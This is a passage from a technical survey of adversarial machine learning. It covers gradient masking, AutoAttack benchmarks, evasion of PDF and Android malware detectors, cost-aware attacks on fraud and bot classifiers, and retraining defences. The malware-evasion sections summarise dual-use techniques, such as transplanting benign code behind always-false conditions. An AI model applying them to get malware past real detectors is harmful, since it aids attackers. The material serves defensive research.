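Attacks computed on the copy trained on ordinary images barely lowered the target's accuracy, which was 87.3 percent without an attack. An attacker facing a network trained to resist attacks would need to train the copy the same way. Carlini and Wagner's loss worked well when computed on the target itself but poorly when computed on a copy. One likely reason is that the loss stops improving once the copy's label changes, so the image ends up just past the copy's boundary, which is in a different place from the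 target's.

Raising κ corrects this. Carlini and Wagner made high-confidence examples on an undefended network and found that they also fooled the distilled one. They recommend this test for any new defence. The attacker can also improve the surrogate by choosing informative inputs, getting the target's labels for them, and retraining on those labels. Biggio and Roli point out that choosing such inputs is a standard problem in active learning, but that nobody had compared the attackers' methods with the established ones at the time of their survey.

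### Masked gradients

Distillation failed as a defence for much the same reason that Biggio's neural networks only looked secure. To distil a network, developers train it with its logits divided by a constant T, then use its output probabilities as labels to train a second network with the same division. The second network's logits are not divided when it is in use, so they are very large. If the correct class led by 5 after division by T = 50, it now leads by 250. The runner-up's probability is about e^(−250), or 10^(−109), which rounds to 0 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

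Most attacks at the time followed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct label. Writing z for the logits, this gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, over all other classes i

When p_y rounds to 1 and every other p_i rounds to 0, the whole expression is 0, so the attacker gets a zero gradient even though the gradients of the logits are nonzero.

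Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost all of the defence's gradient entries were exactly 0, and PGD was ineffective. Croce and Hein then divided the logits by a constant of up to 1,000, which restored the gradient and made PGD much more successful. This division cannot change any predicted label because it keeps the classes in the same order.

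Researchers call this problem gradient masking. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways in which a defence can cause it:

- Shattered gradients, when part of the computation has no useful slope. For example, rounding pixel values produces a staircase, which is flat except at the jumps. An attacker can treat the rounding step as if it left the values unchanged when calculating the slope.
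- Stochastic gradients, when the defence alters the input or the network at random, so that the slope differs each time. The attacker can average over many calculations.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients, often because the defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times over.

The best-known study of the problem, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the study developed attacks to overcome each of the three types.

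*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes it as a warning sign when attacks without access to the model succeed while those with full access fail. More information should never make an attacker weaker. A mild case appears in the 2014 results of Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained a network on fast gradient examples. New examples made using the trained network itself then caused it a 17.9 percent error rate, while examples made using the original network caused 19.6 percent. This small difference suggests that the trained network's own gradient had become slightly less useful for attacking it than the original network's.

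Researchers had begun to assume that a defence was sound if it showed none of five common signs of gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network. They argue that masking can occur without these signs, so a defence that passes the checklist may still be unsound.

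### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to test any classifier without expert tuning. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as evaded if any of them succeeds.

The first two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. In the two-pixel example, steps of 0.15 make the second pixel alternate between 0.35 and 0.50 without reaching 0.4. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, to explore the permitted region, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. In the example, a step of 0.075 from (0.40, 0.35) brings the second pixel to 0.425 and the score to about 0.406, close to the lowest possible value of 0.4.

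One of the two versions uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the logits are 10, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, this equals −6/9, or about −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it unchanged, so a defence can't flatten this loss by inflating the logits. Carlini and Wagner's difference of logits would go from −6 to −600.

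The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and AutoAttack counts it as a success if that point is within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients and keeps those that move the network's output scores closer to a misclassification. It uses up to 5,000 queries.

The four attacks complement one another. The table shows the robust accuracy of four published CIFAR-10 networks against attacks with a budget of about 8 out of 255. Network A is the one whose gradients were almost all 0, and network D is a version of the one trained by Mądry and colleagues.

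| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| B | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| C | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| D | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

A tester who used only cross-entropy would have ranked network C as the safest by far, although it had no robustness at this budget. On network B, FAB failed completely, and the gradient-free attack did better than all three gradient attacks, which is the warning sign described above. Network D's three gradient results are almost identical, and its developers had reported 47.0 percent, only 3 points too high. The conjecture that PGD is about as good as any gradient attack therefore held up well for the network that inspired it, but it fails badly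 when a defence masks the gradient.

On all but one of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. For networks with random components, the attack averages 20 gradient calculations at each step and leaves out FAB, because noise too easily undoes points right on the decision boundary. Croce and Hein present the test as a minimum for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

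### The strongest attacks in 2025

By 2025 there were so many gradient attacks that choosing one had become a research problem. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 of them on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, limiting each to the same number of forward and backward passes. For each network and norm budget, they recorded the lowest robust accuracy that any attack achieved. They scored each attack by how closely it matched these minimums across all budgets, with 100 percent meaning a match at every budget.

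σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD were consistently near the top. The first two are minimum-norm attacks, σ-zero for l_0 and DDN for l_2. Auto-PGD was accurate but slower than PDPGD, especially on the larger ImageNet images. Some of the fastest attacks stopped early and succeeded much less often on more complex networks. The scoring compares attacks only with one another, so if all 102 failed to find a small change that fools the classifier, the best of them would still get a perfect score.

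The choice of software library affected results as much as the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9 percent in one public library and 26 percent in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A developer who picked the wrong library could conclude that a weak classifier was robust, even with one of the best attacks available.

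## From a changed feature vector to a real object

A gradient attack on an image network produces a list of pixel values, which the attacker only has to save as an image file. An attack on a malware detector may produce a feature vector that no working program has. The attacker still needs a working program with those features, or with features close enough to get the same label.

### Running the feature map backwards

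The feature map φ turns an object z into its feature vector x = φ(z). The feature space is the set of these vectors, and the problem space is the set of objects, such as emails, files or transactions. An attacker who has found an evading vector x′ must look for an object z′ with φ(z′) = x′. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. It may have no solution, or it may have many, since different emails can contain the same words.

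As an example, suppose a detector records three things about a PDF file: how often the keyword "/JavaScript" occurs, how often "/Page" occurs, and the file's size in kilobytes. A malicious file has the vector (2, 1, 40). The detector treats JavaScript as a sign of malware and extra pages as a sign of a normal document, so a feature-space attack might return (0, 12, 40). The attacker can't use this vector, because a real file has to meet several conditions:

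- It must still work. If the malicious code is JavaScript, a file without any is harmless.
- Linked features move together. Eleven more pages make the file larger unless the attacker removes something else.
- Some features can only increase safely, like the keyword counts in Biggio and colleagues' PDF test.

A norm budget enforces none of these conditions. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, point out that an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which is a large change by any norm but leaves the malware working. Removing a single JavaScript tag is a tiny change but may break the malware.

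### Training on vectors, testing on files

Developers often harden a classifier by training it on attacks, and nearly all such methods use altered feature vectors because these are quick to compute. Tong and colleagues, including Bo Li and Vorobeychik, tested whether the resulting classifiers also withstand attacks on real PDF files. The final version of their paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2019.

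They hardened each detector by attacking a set of malicious examples, adding the successful attacks to the training data and retraining. They repeated this until they found no new evasions or reached a fixed number of rounds. In one version, the attack changed feature vectors directly, balancing a lower detector score against a smaller change. In the other, it changed real files using EvadeML, a program that randomly deletes, inserts and swaps objects inside a malicious PDF and builds on the variants that look most benign to the detector. EvadeML runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated system, to check whether the file still does harm. Hardening one detector with EvadeML took about six days.

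Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, record which structural paths a file contains, which are the chains of references that lead to its objects. PDFRate records content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. Tong and colleagues tested PDFRate with numerical features and with yes-or-no features that record only whether each value is zero. The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to find an evasion.

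| Detector | Not hardened | Hardened on real files | Hardened on vectors | Hardened on vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 60 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 99 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 96 | 100 | not applicable |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

After the two structural detectors were hardened on vectors, attackers could still evade one with 40 percent of the files and the other with 30 percent. Hardening on vectors worked well for the numerical version of PDFRate, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary files, especially at the low false-alarm rates that operators need. The yes-or-no version needed no hardening against EvadeML, perhaps because an attacker gains nothing by adding a keyword that the file already contains.

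Tong and colleagues also tried using statistics to set the penalty for changing each feature. The penalty was high if the feature was more common in malicious files than in benign ones, and low otherwise. Hardened this way, SL2013 withstood only 10 percent of the attacks, fewer than before hardening.

### Features the attacker has to keep

The last column of the table uses what Tong and colleagues call conserved features. These are features that an attacker can't change on their own without breaking the malware. The method for finding them relies on the sandbox:

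1. Delete each object from a malicious PDF in turn and run the result. If the file is still malicious, the corresponding feature is not conserved.
2. Replace each object that seemed essential with one from a benign file and run the result again. If the file is still malicious, discard that feature too.
3. Repeat this for other malicious files and combine the results. A feature stays on the list unless the files that can do without it are at least three times as numerous as those that need it.

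This produced eight conserved features out of 6,087 for SL2013, seven out of 961 for Hidost and four out of 135 for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. Several involve JavaScript. Others, such as the path "/Pages", are also common in harmless files, so they do little to identify malware and ordinary feature selection tends to miss them. When Tong and colleagues trained a sparse linear version of SL2013 with eight features, only three were conserved. The model needed 510 features to include all eight conserved ones.

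Hardening on vectors worked better when the simulated attacker couldn't change conserved features. The share of malicious files still detected after EvadeML's attack rose from 60 to 87 percent for SL2013 and from 70 to 100 percent for Hidost. A likely reason is that an unrestricted simulated attacker can evade the detector by deleting the malicious code, so the detector learns from files that no attacker would send.

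It isn't clear how exact the list has to be. Fixing only the JavaScript features, as an expert might, raised SL2013 to 100 percent but left Hidost at 53 percent.

A detector that uses only conserved features is a poor alternative. SL2013 withstood every EvadeML attack when it used only its eight conserved features, but it missed 11 percent of malicious files when it blocked 4 percent of benign ones. Attacks that exploited a bug in PDFRate's feature extraction always evaded the version that used only its four conserved features. The version that used all the features, and was hardened with those four held constant, withstood 98 percent of the same attacks.

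A detector hardened on real files may learn to resist only the attack used in training. Most detectors hardened on EvadeML failed every time against MalGAN, a neural network that adds benign features to malware, while those hardened with conserved features withstood it completely. Tong and colleagues count MalGAN as a real attack because adding features is easy to implement, but it changes feature vectors, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on files.

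They also tested reverse mimicry, which puts malicious code inside a benign PDF. This evaded most of the detectors hardened on EvadeML. It also got a substantial share of files past the detectors that used only conserved structural features, by placing JavaScript at paths that SL2013 and Hidost don't record. Hardening can't make a detector use information that its feature map discards. Li and Vorobeychik found the same weakness in spam filters that drop synonyms.

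### Transplanting code into Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues group the requirements for a problem-space attack into four:

- Available transformations: the changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics: what the object must still do, checked by automated tests.
- Plausibility: whether the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: whether the change survives steps outside the classifier, such as compressing an image or removing unused code from a program.

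Meeting these requirements usually changes features that the attacker didn't intend to change. If the attacker wants to change the vector by δ, the real object ends up with

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where η contains the side effects. For example, code that calls a function also needs valid inputs for it and may depend on other parts of the program, all of which can add features.

Suppose a linear detector gives an app a score of 3 and blocks anything above 0. The attacker can add a feature with a weight of −2, but the code for it also adds a feature with a weight of +0.5, so the score falls by only 1.5. The code for another feature, with a weight of −1.6, may also add one with a weight of −0.3, so the score falls by 1.9. The second piece of code lowers the score more, though an attacker going by the gradient alone would choose the first. Adding both lowers the score to −0.4, and the app passes.

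The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues measures these side effects in advance. It takes slices of code from benign apps, puts each into a nearly empty app, and records which features appear. It then adds slices to each malicious app, starting with those expected to lower the score most, until the classifier labels the app benign. The attack places the new code behind a condition that is always false, so the app behaves as before. It builds the condition from a hard logic puzzle so that software looking for unused code can't easily tell that the new code never runs.

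They tested the attack on DREBIN, a linear detector with yes-or-no features, and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker must change more features. The dataset had about 170,000 apps, and the attacker knew each detector completely. Every malicious app that the software could modify without an error evaded detection. Errors in the code-editing tool ruled out 10 to 27 percent of apps, depending on the detector and how far past the decision boundary the attacker aimed. Most modifications took less than 100 seconds.

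Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but the resulting apps had much the same general statistics as those that evaded DREBIN, and most were within the normal range for benign apps. An l_p norm overstated Sec-SVM's protection because one slice of code can add many features at once.

Pierazzi and colleagues did only limited tests of whether the apps still worked, installing and starting each one on an emulator. To preserve the malicious behaviour, they relied on the inserted code never running, so the attack shouldn't affect a detector that watches what an app does.

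A detector whose score can only rise when an app gains features would block this attack, but Pierazzi and colleagues cite a test on Windows malware in which that restriction reduced detection by 13 percent on average. An attacker could also do the reverse and put malicious code into a benign app.

### What a change costs in money

Fraud detectors use tabular data, in which each column has its own meaning and units. The columns might be payment amount, customer age and phone type. An l_1 norm counts one dollar and one year as equal changes, and no norm gives a natural distance between an Android phone and an iPhone. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue that it hardly matters whether such changes are noticeable. A fraudster who can raise a payment from $200 to $2,000 without detection would gladly do so.

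They return to the idea of prices, which Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek had used before research on images made norms standard. Their cost function can assign any price to any change, including different prices for raising and lowering the same feature. They also give each attack a gain g, so its profit, or utility, is

u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

The attacker goes ahead only if the profit reaches some minimum. Suppose a fraudster can disguise a payment by getting a different type of card for $20 and a new email address for $1. Spending that $21 is worthwhile for a $2,000 payment but not for a $15 one. A test with a budget of $10 would count both payments as safe, and one with a budget of $30 would count both as vulnerable.

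Kireev and colleagues find attacks with a greedy search that repeatedly makes the change that most improves the classifier's score per dollar. They tried it on card payment records and on Twitter accounts, where the attacker could buy older accounts, likes and retweets to make a bot look human. The table shows the success rate, averaged over three types of classifier.

| Data | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Cost no higher than the gain | No limit |
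|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 45% ($10) | 57% ($30) | 56% | 68% |
| Twitter bots | 80% ($1,000) | 85% ($10,000) | 22% | 87% |

An attacker with $1,000 to spend on each account could disguise four in five bots, but only about one in five were worth the money. The attacker could profit from most of the card payments that could be disguised. Successful attacks on one neural network earned an average profit of $125 each.

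The operator has to estimate these prices, but Kireev and colleagues note that a lower bound is enough, because a classifier that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. Their tests treat the features the attacker can change as independent, so the tests don't cover the linked features that complicate attacks on software.

An operator could also drop every feature that the attacker can change. This barely lowered accuracy on Twitter bots, from 77.5 to 77.3 percent. But accuracy fell from 75.5 to 68.5 percent on card payments, and from 68.0 to 55.6 percent on home-loan applications, where guessing would get about 50 percent.

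### Whether real attackers use optimisation

There is little sign that criminals use the many published methods for computing evasions. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning phishing detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

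This sample could have missed the most sophisticated attacks because it contained only pages near the decision boundary, and an attacker who optimised for a confident wrong label would end up well past it. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

They also explain why a gradient may be of little use in practice. Facebook's spam detection combines machine learning with other methods in several layers. The early layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the deep learning layer at the end. The system also doesn't respond instantly, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped.

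Human skill can replace much of the computation. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners last. Query counts are the usual measure of an attacker's effort, but they leave out the time people spend preparing the attack. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none included people's time.

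Published lists of real attacks need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mainly from a public catalogue by the research organisation MITRE. One problem it identifies is that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, so it is unclear who else would want to. Another is that some attacks wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants.

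*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical because outsiders can't see or query the model, and because the features depend on one another. It describes simple changes made blindly as the most practical attacks. It also states that no attacker has used gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't new evidence about what attackers do.

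### Why worst-case tests can still be useful

An attacker can optimise without gradients. EvadeML uses only random edits and the detector's scores, yet it evaded the unhardened SL2013 with 84 percent of files and the numerical version of PDFRate with 98 percent. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose promising changes and then tries many of them, and notes that an attacker without gradients could run almost the same search by choosing the candidates at random.

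Testing in feature space also has a logical justification, because Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. If a real file z′ evades the detector, its vector φ(z′) is itself an evading vector. A proof that no permitted vector evades the detector would therefore rule out every real attack, known or unknown. A feature-space attack doesn't always imply a real one, since an evading vector may correspond to no real object, but it does if the attacker can set every feature independently to any permitted value, as with the pixels of an image.

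A worst-case test in feature space covers real attacks only if it permits every vector that a real object could have, and a small norm budget leaves many of these out. A malware author can add hundreds of harmless features, which exceeds a budget of 20, so a classifier's robustness within that budget is weak evidence that it would withstand such an attacker. For software, a worst-case test is more informative if it fixes the conserved features and allows large changes to the rest.

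### Features inside a neural network

The word "feature" has a third meaning in work on neural networks. Researchers often use it for activations, the numbers that each layer computes from its input, rather than for pixels or properties that a developer chose. Pierazzi and colleagues treat the calculation of activations as another feature map. Unlike the map from a program to its features, this one is differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels.

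One type of attack makes these internal values match those of another image. If h(x) is the list of activations at some layer, the attacker chooses a guide image x_g and solves

minimise ‖h(x′) − h(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε

The budget ε limits how much the pixels can change, so the result is a real image that looks like x. Sabour, Cao and colleagues described this attack in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015) and found that changes too small to notice could give an image almost the same activations as a completely different picture. The attack doesn't need a class label, so it could also work on a system that compares images by their activations, such as an image search engine.

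Another type of attack changes the activations directly, replacing h(x) with h(x) + δ and running the remaining layers. An outsider who can submit only images can't do this, so it is mainly a tool for testing and training networks. The budget limits the size of δ, but its units have no fixed meaning. In a network of rectified linear units, a developer can double one layer's weights and biases and halve the next layer's weights without changing any label. This doubles all the distances between activations at the first of these layers, so a budget of 1 allows only half as much relative change as before. A sensible budget is therefore relative, such as a tenth of the typical length of h(x).

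The inverse problem also arises when an attack changes activations, since there may be no image that produces h(x) + δ. A successful attack on the activations therefore doesn't prove that an attacker could succeed by changing the image. An exhaustive search that finds no successful attack can be more informative. Suppose a pixel change of size at most ε changes the activations by at most Lε. If no activation change up to that size alters the label, no pixel change within ε does either.

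## Training a classifier so that evasion costs more

The attacks described so far assume a fixed classifier, but its operator could have chosen weights that make evasion harder. Dalvi and colleagues designed their filter to anticipate a disguise, but only one made to evade the previous filter. In 2014 Li and Vorobeychik addressed the harder problem of choosing weights when every attacker will look for a way past the new classifier.

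### A game in which the operator moves first

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. One player commits to a strategy, and the others respond to it. Here the operator commits to a linear classifier. Each attacker then responds within a cost budget and a query budget. The operator wants the weights that will do best after all the attackers have responded:

minimise α Σ_benign l(−w·x_j) + (1 − α) Σ_malicious l(w·F(x_j; w)) + λ‖w‖_1

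F(x_j; w) is the message that attacker j sends when the weights are w, and the threshold is 0. The hinge loss, l(s) = max(0, 1 − s), is zero if the classifier gets a message right by a margin of at least 1, and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. The constant α sets how much blocking legitimate mail matters compared with missing spam. The last term penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This makes many weights exactly zero, so training also selects which features to keep.

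In the toy filter, "lottery winner" scores 4 above the threshold, so its hinge loss is zero and it doesn't change the weights in ordinary training. But an attacker who can change one word deletes "lottery", which lowers the score to the threshold and raises the loss to 1. The operator could prevent this by raising the weight of "winner" from 2 to 4. Deleting either word would then leave the message 2 above the threshold, so the attacker would send the original, which has no loss.

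However, a legitimate email containing only "winner" would also score 2 above the threshold, raising its loss from 1 to 3. With one message of each kind in the training data and a negligible penalty, the new weight would be better only if α were below 1/3.

### Writing the attackers into the program

A tiny change in the weights can change which evasion has the lowest cost. F then jumps, so the operator can't simply follow a gradient. Li and Vorobeychik instead use a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1 and every constraint is linear.

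The program works from a list of possible attack messages. The variable z_aj is 1 if attacker j chooses message a, and each attacker chooses exactly one. Another variable, r_b, is 1 if the classifier labels message b benign. For every attacker j and every message b on the list,

Σ_a z_aj c_aj ≤ c_bj + M(1 − r_b)

where c_aj is what message a costs attacker j, and M is a very large number. If the classifier labels b benign, the attacker's choice can't cost more than b. If it labels b malicious, the right-hand side is so large that b imposes no limit. When the chosen message is over the cost budget, the program puts the attacker's original message in its place.

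The full program would be far too large to solve. The Enron training set has about 1,600 spam messages, each representing a separate attacker, and even 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion attack messages. Li and Vorobeychik cluster the spam into 100 groups and use the average of each group as one attacker's ideal message. In their tests, 80 to 100 groups gave close to the lowest error while saving a lot of running time. They build the list of attack messages as they go:

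1. Start with some random attack messages and solve the program to get the weights.
2. For each of the 100 attackers, run a version of Lowd and Meek's search against those weights.
3. Add the evasions it finds to the list and solve the program again.
4. Stop when the search finds nothing new.

Because the search is approximate, the loop can stop while a cheaper evasion remains undiscovered.

### Stronger attackers lead to more features

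This method, which Li and Vorobeychik call SMA, did much better in their 2014 tests than an ordinary SVM and two versions of an earlier approach, Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg prediction game. It did so on all three collections, whether attackers had a cost budget of 5 and a query budget of 5 or a cost budget of 20 and a query budget of 10.

SMA had an advantage in the test because it was trained against the same kind of attacker it then faced. The earlier game restricts the form of the attacker's costs and assumes that features can take any value, which poorly suits features that record whether a word is present or absent.

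The 2018 version of the work also compares SMA with an SVM trained with a penalty on its largest weight. By the dual-norm formula, the smallest l_1 change that evades a linear classifier equals the gap divided by the largest weight, so this penalty should force an attacker to make larger changes. Li and Vorobeychik report that SMA still did significantly better.

SMA also kept more features as the attackers' query budget grew. This fits the paper's argument that developers who ignore evasion drop too many features. A classifier with only a few features has to give them large weights, so an attacker can evade it with a few changes.

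The main limitation of SMA is scale. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) puts its limit at 10 to 30 features, while real spam filters may use thousands.

### Retraining until no new evasion appears

Their alternative, RAD, is a retraining loop like the one Tong and colleagues used to harden PDF detectors. In each round, the operator trains the classifier, computes the attacker's best response for every original malicious example, and adds any new responses to the data, labelled malicious. The loop stops when a round produces no new responses.

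Lowd and Meek had retrained their filters once on disguised spam. RAD repeats the retraining and keeps the evasions from every round, so that fixing a new evasion doesn't let an old one succeed again. The loop must stop if the number of possible feature vectors is finite, and in the experiments it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

When RAD stops in this way, its training loss is an upper bound on the adversarial risk, which is the loss on the original training data after every attacker has responded. The training loss includes each attacker's response to the final classifier, and the other examples can't lower the total because no loss is negative. For example, if a spam message has a loss of 0.2 in its original form, 0.3 in an earlier disguise and 0.5 in the attacker's current response, it contributes 1.0 to the training loss but only 0.5 to the adversarial risk.

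The guarantee holds only if RAD keeps every evasion it adds, so an operator who removes or reweights some of them to restore the original balance between malicious and benign examples loses the bound. The attack used in training must also be the best one available, and finding the best evasion is often NP-hard.

Li and colleagues approximate the attacker's best evasion with a greedy search that picks a feature at random, changes it in whatever way most helps the attacker, and repeats. They run the search from several random starting points and prove a weaker bound that allows for the search sometimes failing. With 1,000 malicious examples and a search that misses the best evasion 1 percent of the time, the bound on the number of errors rises by about 10, plus a statistical margin.

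### How well retraining worked

On Enron emails with 30 yes-or-no features, RAD did nearly as well as SMA and ran much faster. The larger tests used 2,000 word features from the Enron emails and the 784 pixels of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear SVM and a neural network with three hidden layers, and varied the attacker's penalty for changing an input. When the penalty was small, attacks sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary classifiers, especially on email. The retrained classifiers kept very high accuracy at almost every penalty level.

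Retraining also did no significant harm when there was no attack, and it sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered digits.

These results look a little too good, because an attacker whose changes cost almost nothing could send an exact copy of a legitimate email, which any accurate filter has to deliver. If a classifier's accuracy barely depends on the attacker's costs, the greedy search may have missed some evasions. The tests used the same kind of search as the training, so they couldn't reveal this. Tong and colleagues later found that most PDF detectors retrained on one attack failed completely against another.

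RAD needs a model of the attacker's costs, but a wrong model did surprisingly little harm. Filters trained against one cost function also resisted attackers with a different one, including attackers who could swap equivalent words. Li and colleagues also modelled human behaviour, based on the experiment in which Ke and colleagues paid participants to edit spam. Retraining an SVM on the model's output made it noticeably better at catching the emails that participants had actually written. The participants were much weaker attackers than the optimisation, so optimised attacks may overstate the risk from people working by hand.

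The 2018 version focuses on yes-or-no features and covers two kinds of attacker. One looks for the smallest feature change that evades the classifier within a budget, and the other weighs a lower score against the size of the change needed to get it. Li and Vorobeychik solve the operator's problem for both with SMA, which handles dozens of features, and treat RAD as an approximation that handles thousands.

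### Adversarial training of deep networks

Developers of image networks use a similar method, adversarial training. The network's weights θ should minimise the average loss on images that an attacker has altered to make that loss as large as possible:

minimise over θ: E_(x,y) [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε ]

E is the average over training images x with labels y. As in the Stackelberg game, the developer chooses first and anticipates the attacker's response. But this attacker tries to maximize the loss within a fixed budget, whereas Li and Vorobeychik's attackers try to evade the classifier with small changes.

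Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use typical settings for CIFAR-10. In outline, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images and add a random change within the budget to each one.
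2. Keep θ fixed and take 10 attack steps. Each step moves every colour value by up to 2/255, and the total change can't exceed 8/255.
3. Keep the altered images fixed and move the weights so as to reduce the loss: θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where η is the learning rate.

Suppose a linear classifier with a hinge loss has weights (1, 2) and a threshold of 0, and a malicious example has the features (1, 0.1). The score is 1.2, so the loss is zero and ordinary training on this example does not change the weights. With an l_∞ budget of 0.2, the attacker changes the features to (0.8, −0.1), which lowers the score to 0.6 and raises the loss to 0.4. A training step on the altered example, with a learning rate of 0.5, changes the weights to (1.4, 1.95) and raises that example's score to 0.925.

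The second weight fell because the attacker had changed that feature from weak evidence of malice to weak evidence against it. The feature was still useful on unaltered examples, so relying on it less can slightly reduce accuracy on them.

Unlike RAD, adversarial training produces new attacks at every step and discards the old ones. Li and Vorobeychik point out that their guarantee for RAD no longer holds when attacks alternate with gradient steps, particularly if the altered examples replace the originals. The evidence that adversarial training works is therefore experimental, such as how well Mądry and colleagues' network held up under AutoAttack.

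A popular variant called TRADES trains on both versions of each image. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives its loss as

L(f_θ(x), y) + β KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x′))

where x′ is the altered image. The first term rewards the correct label on the original image. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attack shifts the network's output probabilities. A larger β puts more emphasis on keeping the output stable. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested both kinds of loss on networks that already had ordinary or robust training, and TRADES did better overall, especially for the larger networks.

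### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's accuracy with and without an attack, but rarely the accuracy it would have had with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made that comparison for 186 published networks. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The comparison with the same architecture covers only the 90 networks that had an exact match. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

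| Images and training budget | Networks | Average accuracy without an attack | Gap to ordinary training, same architecture | Gap between the ten most robust networks and the best ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l_∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, l_∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 13.1 |

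On CIFAR-10, a gap of 7.9 points means that the network mislabels about 12 percent of images instead of 4 percent. That is a large loss of accuracy for an operator who rarely faces attacks.

Neither gap perfectly isolates the effect of adversarial training. The best ordinary networks often have better architectures, which exaggerates the gap in the last column. The comparison by architecture may understate the effect, because many robust networks were trained on extra data, and Bunzel's ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe.

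The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary classifiers has narrowed but not closed. One of the more successful approaches combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and comes within 4.3 points of the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Better training methods tend to bring small improvements. *Generalist++* (2025) raised the ordinary accuracy of a robust ImageNet network from 64.0 to 65.5 percent, and its accuracy under attack by 0.9 points.

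Li and colleagues saw no such drawback when they retrained classifiers on spam and digits. Those tasks are easier, with only two classes in the main tests. Their method, RAD, also alters only the malicious examples, whereas adversarial training alters images of every class, so the network needs a margin on both sides of every boundary.

### Protection against other norms

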